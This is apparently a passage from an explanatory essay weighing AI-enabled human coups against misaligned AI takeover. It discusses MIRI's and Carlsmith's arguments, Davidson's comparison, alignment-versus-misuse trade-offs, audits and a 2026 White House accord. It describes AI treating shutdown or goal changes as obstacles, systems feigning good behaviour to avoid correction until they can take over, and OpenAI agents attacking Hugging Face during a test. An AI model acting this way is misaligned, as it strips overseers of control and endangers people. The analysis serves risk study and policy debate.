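Another proposed remedy is security, which has to apply to a company's leaders too. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to ensure that not even a chief executive can secretly use a model without safeguards. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September 2026 could help if they can see what senior staff do with internal models. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has some power over its leaders. Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors OpenAI's change of legal structure, reports in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors and halt the release of a model. Nearly a year after the change, the group had found only limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job.

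Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command. Companies still choose what to disclose about the work they give to AI. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common disclosure standard, covering especially how much of that work people review and which decisions AI makes.

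Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to a coup, but some are harder to remove than others. A president can dismiss an inspector, but if a company's model refuses illegal orders, the president cannot easily change it unless the company gives in. Davidson and his co-authors also think leaders have a reason to agree to safeguards now, while none of them knows who will have the best chance of seizing power. A president who expects a company to seize power first, or a company that fears the president will, is better off if neither can.

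## Would a seizure of power by people be likelier or worse than one by AI?

A coup of the kind that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe needs AI that obeys the plotter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that AI much more capable than people would obey anyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, as Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. If they are right, the builder's motives would hardly matter, because a tyrant and a philanthropist would both lose control of it.

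Some people fear an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Such a takeover would result from a technical error.

### Why the builder's motives might not matter

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that useful AI has to pursue goals over long periods and get round obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. On this argument, a far more capable system would treat an attempt to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle. It would also compete with people for resources, without needing to hate anyone or fear death.

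The outcome then depends on giving the system the right goal, which MIRI thinks developers can't do. Developers design a procedure that adjusts a huge network until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand little of what goes on inside it. A system can score well for reasons nobody intended. In MIRI's analogy, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and produced people who like sweet food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

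MIRI separates the problem of choosing a good goal for an AI system from the problem of getting the system to adopt any chosen goal. It thinks developers are nowhere near solving the second problem for a superintelligent system, and a would-be dictator would face the same difficulty as everyone else.

Engineers usually learn from failures. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts spacecraft with superintelligence. An agency that crashes a lander can spend hundreds of millions of dollars and try again a few years later, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, failing to control superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

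A reviewer for Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Some philosophers also doubt that AI would seek extreme power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses Sharadin's objection that total control might help an AI system little more than moderate influence would, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that the benefits would be large if its goal had no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight". They accept that a system with limited goals might be misaligned and still pose a fairly low risk of takeover.

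Today's systems offer mixed evidence. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 got much of what they asked for, so people can already get AI to carry out modest aims. MIRI answers that good behaviour in a weak system watched by its developers is little evidence of how a powerful system they cannot stop would behave. This is a fair warning, but it also means that hardly any evidence short of a catastrophe could count against the theory, which is a reason to doubt a figure as high as 90%.

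### Carlsmith's estimate and the decision to deploy

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that losing control of AI would be worse than an ordinary accident because the AI could work against people trying to regain control, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as strategy or research, make and carry out plans, and accurately represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He then estimates the probability of each step towards catastrophe by 2070, given the earlier ones.

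| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
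| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable and subjective, and found that low or high guesses at each step moved the result between about 1% and 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These figures are dated, since he chose them before ChatGPT existed. Treating the first step as certain, with the others unchanged, would raise the product only to about 8%.

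Carlsmith also asked why anyone would release a system that might turn against them. If engineers could not stop planes from crashing, we would expect people to stay on the ground. He answers that a system may behave well in tests and be very useful, so its developers may misjudge it or think the risk worth taking. They may want profit, prestige, scientific progress, or power for themselves or their country, or they may want to stop a competitor from releasing something similar first. Much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people, as it does with carbon emissions. He also notes that many people have risked their own lives for power or glory.

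The risk also grows with the number of developers. If, for example, each of ten fairly careful developers had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

In Carlsmith's argument, the desire for power is therefore one of several motives that make people more likely to deploy a system with a technical error. Even MIRI's argument needs somebody to have a reason for building the system. But Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so we can't use it to judge whether a seizure of power by people is less likely than one by AI.

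### Which is likelier?

Very capable AI would mostly pose one danger or the other, depending on whether developers can control it. If they cannot, the AI may take over, but if they can, whoever gives it orders may do so. The forum post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* makes this point by supposing that researchers solve alignment, which would give immense power to the people in charge of the systems.

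Suppose, with invented figures, that uncontrolled AI would take over 50% of the time and that people with controllable AI would seize power 20% of the time. If developers have an 80% chance of being able to control their AI, a seizure by people is more likely than one by AI, at 16% against 10%. If that chance is 30%, people seize power 6% of the time and AI 35%. The two are equally likely when the chance of control is about 71%. On MIRI's view that chance is presumably below 10%, so AI would be more likely to take over even if people with controllable AI always seized power.

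Anyone comparing the two likelihoods has to judge how hard alignment is as well as how ambitious people are. The experts in the Delphi study rated misalignment and power centralization about equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

Some trends make both dangers worse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, and only a few organisations may be able to afford them. Amodei has described AGI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and the post asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule that country. Its writer worries that concentrated power, in either form, could be the "default path".

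### Which is worse? Davidson's comparison

The likelier kind of takeover may still be the less harmful one. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025), who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a person or small group.

Davidson expects an average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than an average person does. He argues that evolution rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, and that everyday life often still does. Developers, by contrast, mostly reward AI for being helpful and kind, and they can watch it far more closely than society watches anyone.

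But a person or AI system that takes over the world is likely to be worse than average, and Davidson argues that this could reverse the comparison. We know roughly how much people's values vary but much less about the values of future AI, so the range of possible AI values is wider, and the worst of them could be much worse than the worst human values.

In an invented example, people's values are scored on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems get a better average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, to reflect our ignorance of their values. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who would do so score −2.4 on average, and the AI systems −3.6.

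Davidson then corrects this picture, because bad values are not the main reason someone seizes power. An agent with generous aims may also want control in order to carry them out. Respect for law, property and other people's freedom stops most of us. An AI that took over would have failed to learn this restraint, but it might still have learned many of the good aims its developers tried to teach it.

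We can add this to the example by treating restraint as a separate trait. Suppose the same shares as before, about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems, have too little restraint to refuse power. Suppose also that restraint correlates with good values at 0.6 in people, because those who ignore rules are often callous, but at only 0.3 in AI systems.

| Average score for values (invented) | People | AI |
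|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Those who seize power, if bad values decide it | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Those who seize power, if lack of restraint decides it | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The last row favours AI, and the only change is the link between restraint and good values. Nobody knows how strong that link would be in a superhuman system. Davidson expects people who seize power to have dark triad traits, though evidence from ordinary workplaces shows only a weak link between such traits and becoming a leader.

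He adds that people may be cruel out of sadism or revenge, which seems less likely in AI. A human ruler would also probably make more stupid and damaging mistakes, but one who took good advice from AI could avoid them. A secure dictator would have less practical reason to harm anyone, with no rivals left to fear.

Davidson doubts his own argument mainly because of how AI is trained. Developers increasingly train AI on automatically scored tasks, such as writing software, which rewards productivity more than kindness. An AI shaped mostly by such training might use the future for something nearly worthless to people. OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, behaved roughly as one would expect if this doubt is justified. They showed no sign of cruelty, but concern for the company did not stop them.

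### What his readers replied

Many of the replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* came in the comments on a forum copy. One reader thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because AI would then be both more likely to take over and more likely to have bad values when it did. Davidson had assumed that good training mostly works, which MIRI denies.

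Another reader objected that training cannot separate good goals from bad ones in a very capable system, since any such system would behave well to avoid correction until it had a chance to take over. Others pointed to cases in which AI learned a goal its trainers had not intended. A system meant to recognise tumours, for example, learned to recognise rulers, presumably because doctors had often put one beside a tumour in the photographs. Researchers can name the mistaken goal in such a simple case, but one reader suspected that the goals of complex systems would be much stranger, though he admitted he had no strong evidence for this.

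Readers disagreed more sharply about extinction. One argued that a dictator would keep some people alive, because most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if only to see them cower. AI with unpredictable goals, by contrast, might have no use for anyone. Another reader replied that past conquerors needed followers, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI might do so. The first reader doubted that AI companions would satisfy such people, and added that extinction, unlike tyranny, leaves no survivors who can hope for change.

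That last point seems to me the best reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one, but advanced AI weakens it too. Tyrannies have often ended when the tyrant died or the army changed sides, and a ruler with loyal machines and life-extending medicine might avoid both. Some readers would also prefer extinction to rule by a person who enjoyed causing pain. The comparison depends partly on how much worse death is than permanent subjection, which is a value judgment that facts about AI can't settle.

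A few writers are more hopeful about human rulers. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is cautiously optimistic about one or a few people controlling superintelligence. It argues that people tend to improve in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. A collaborator, however, expected terrible outcomes. Russell thought that autocrats grow more tyrannical the longer they rule, and the history of autocracy mostly supports him, though no autocrat has ever been as secure as the paper's argument requires.

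### When a coup becomes an AI takeover

One of Davidson's readers pointed out that the two dangers he compares as alternatives are not fully distinct. Anyone who took over the world would watch, decide and act largely through AI, and an AI that took over would start out inside an organisation of people.

An attempt by people to seize power could easily turn into a seizure by AI. A company leader planning a coup might train a model to stop refusing orders, keep auditors away from it and connect it to weapons. Each step would also remove a safeguard that could have revealed or contained misalignment. A model that had obeyed only because obedience was useful to it would have less reason to obey once the leader had dismissed everyone who could switch it off.

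The risk that the AI will turn on a plotter could deter a careful one. The imaginary president described earlier would attempt a coup only if its chance of success was above 70%, and loyal AI gave a chance of 80%. If there is also a 20% chance that the AI will turn on the president afterwards, which would be as bad for the president as a failed coup, the chance of ruling for life is 80% × 80% = 64%, below the 70% the president requires.

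The risk that AI will disobey would not deter overconfident people. A ruler surrounded by flatterers could misjudge AI as badly as NASA's managers misjudged the shuttle. The deterrent also disappears if researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient, which is one way progress on alignment could help a plotter.

### Does reducing misalignment increase misuse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem in general. An aligned AI system tries to do what its designers or users want, even if that is something terrible. People can hardly carry out a long plan with an AI system they cannot control, so methods that make AI more controllable plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

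Developers already use several methods to change how a model behaves. In one, people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In another, researchers find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to something like honesty, and strengthen it. The same methods can make a model less honest or more willing to help with an attack, and a small amount of further training can undo its safety training. Customers can try to trick a model with clever requests, but people who hold its files can change it directly. The most dangerous misusers are therefore its designers and anyone who steals the files or coerces the designers.

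The incidents already described are a rough test of the claim. Anthropic's model sometimes invented passwords for the hackers who used it in 2025, which fits the claim, since a more honest and accurate model would have served them better. In the Hugging Face attack, better alignment would have prevented harm without obviously helping anyone do wrong. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also counts as alignment, and it makes misuse by ordinary customers harder. The trade-off is real in some cases, but it depends on whose wishes the model serves and who can retrain it.

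Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that aligning AI with human goals wouldn't inevitably help people seize power. In principle, an AI system could serve everyone whose interests count, leaving nobody for it to harm. They distinguish a system whose goals match what its owners want today from one whose goals change as its owners' do. Someone plotting to seize power needs the second kind. Safety researchers often want it too, because people can correct the system when they find a mistake, but a system that accepts every correction will also accept a tyrant's. A system with fixed goals is harder to hijack, but also harder to repair if those goals are wrong.

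They suggest more work on methods that seem to avoid the trade-off, such as making a model behave consistently when people try to trick it. They also favour "AI control", which limits and monitors what an AI can do in case it is misaligned. They call their conclusion necessarily speculative, and nobody has measured how much any method adds to the risk of a coup. They note that alignment could still be worthwhile even if it always helped misusers somewhat. If MIRI is right that nobody can give superintelligent AI a chosen goal, the trade-off would arise only with weaker systems, though those might be strong enough for a coup.

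### One project or many

The conflict is clearer in proposals about who should build the most powerful AI, such as having a government merge the leading companies into one project. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams mean less danger, and a single team would have no reason to neglect safety in order to win. One project could also stop others from spreading dangerous tools. But it would give a few people exclusive access to the strongest systems, one of the conditions that make an AI-enabled coup easier. It also would not end a race with another country, and might start one by alarming that country.

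At the other extreme, companies could publish the files of their strongest models, so that nobody had a monopoly. Independent researchers could then study the models, which would help with alignment. But anyone could also remove the safeguards, and no developer could recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that in some realistic situations publication would reduce one risk and raise the other, though they are unsure how it would affect each.

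| Remedy | Likely effect on AI takeover | Likely effect on a seizure of power by people |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the leading projects into one | Lower, if it ends a race | Higher |
| Publish the strongest models | Probably higher | Lower for coups by insiders, higher for attacks by outsiders |
| Protect model files from theft | Lower | Lower for thieves, unchanged for the owners |
| Audit both the models and the people who use them | Lower | Lower |

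Whether a policy does good can depend on which disaster is worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that merging projects would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of a seizure of power by people from 2% to 8%. If the two disasters are equally bad, the merger does harm, since the total risk rises from 12% to 14%. If AI takeover is more than one and a half times as bad, the merger does good. Someone who agrees with Davidson should oppose this merger, but someone who thinks that AI would kill everyone and a dictator would not should probably support it.

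A middle course is to keep a few projects and bind them all to the same safety rules. This would reduce the advantage of cutting corners and leave each project able to check the others. Someone outside the projects would have to verify that they follow the rules.

### Audits, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a uniform improvement if it reduces one of these risks without raising the other. Their examples include easing races, making developers liable for harm, requiring risk assessments by outsiders with full access, and requiring "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use). Easing races does not always pass their test, because a merger eases a race but also concentrates power. Outside assessment does better, because an auditor who reads a model's training data might find signs of either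 misalignment or a secret loyalty.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

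An external auditor with enough access could reduce both dangers. An auditor who tested only the models on sale would miss a chief executive using an internal model without safeguards. They would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety evaluations routinely cover misuse by a system's designers and people who steal it, as well as by customers. The accord would be much more useful if its auditors did this and could publish what they found.

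It does less about seizures of power by a head of state, because its controls apply to companies. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An official who answers to the president may be able to restrain a company, but is badly placed to restrain a president who wants loyal AI.

Carlsmith expected early failures to prompt corrections of this sort. He noted that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that human cloning has generally been avoided. The accord came fairly quickly, 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But he warned that corrections can fail if AI improves too fast, or if safer methods put careful developers at a disadvantage. A voluntary accord does not remove that disadvantage, since a company that takes its audits seriously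 may lose time to one that does not.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, who could see more than an occasional auditor. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack could not check why OpenAI's managers had missed the earlier warnings. Permanent evaluators might have seen those warnings arrive. If they could also see how senior staff used internal models, they would be a check on people plotting to seize power as well as on misaligned AI.

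The evaluators would still have access only by permission, however, and a leader with something to hide could restrict it, so they need the freedom to tell the public when that happens. The law that Amodei wants, under which regulators could block a model's release, would give some force to an evaluator's findings. It would also let the government decide which companies may sell the strongest AI. A president could abuse that power to favour a loyal company, unless courts could overturn the regulator's decisions and the evaluators also reported to the legislature.
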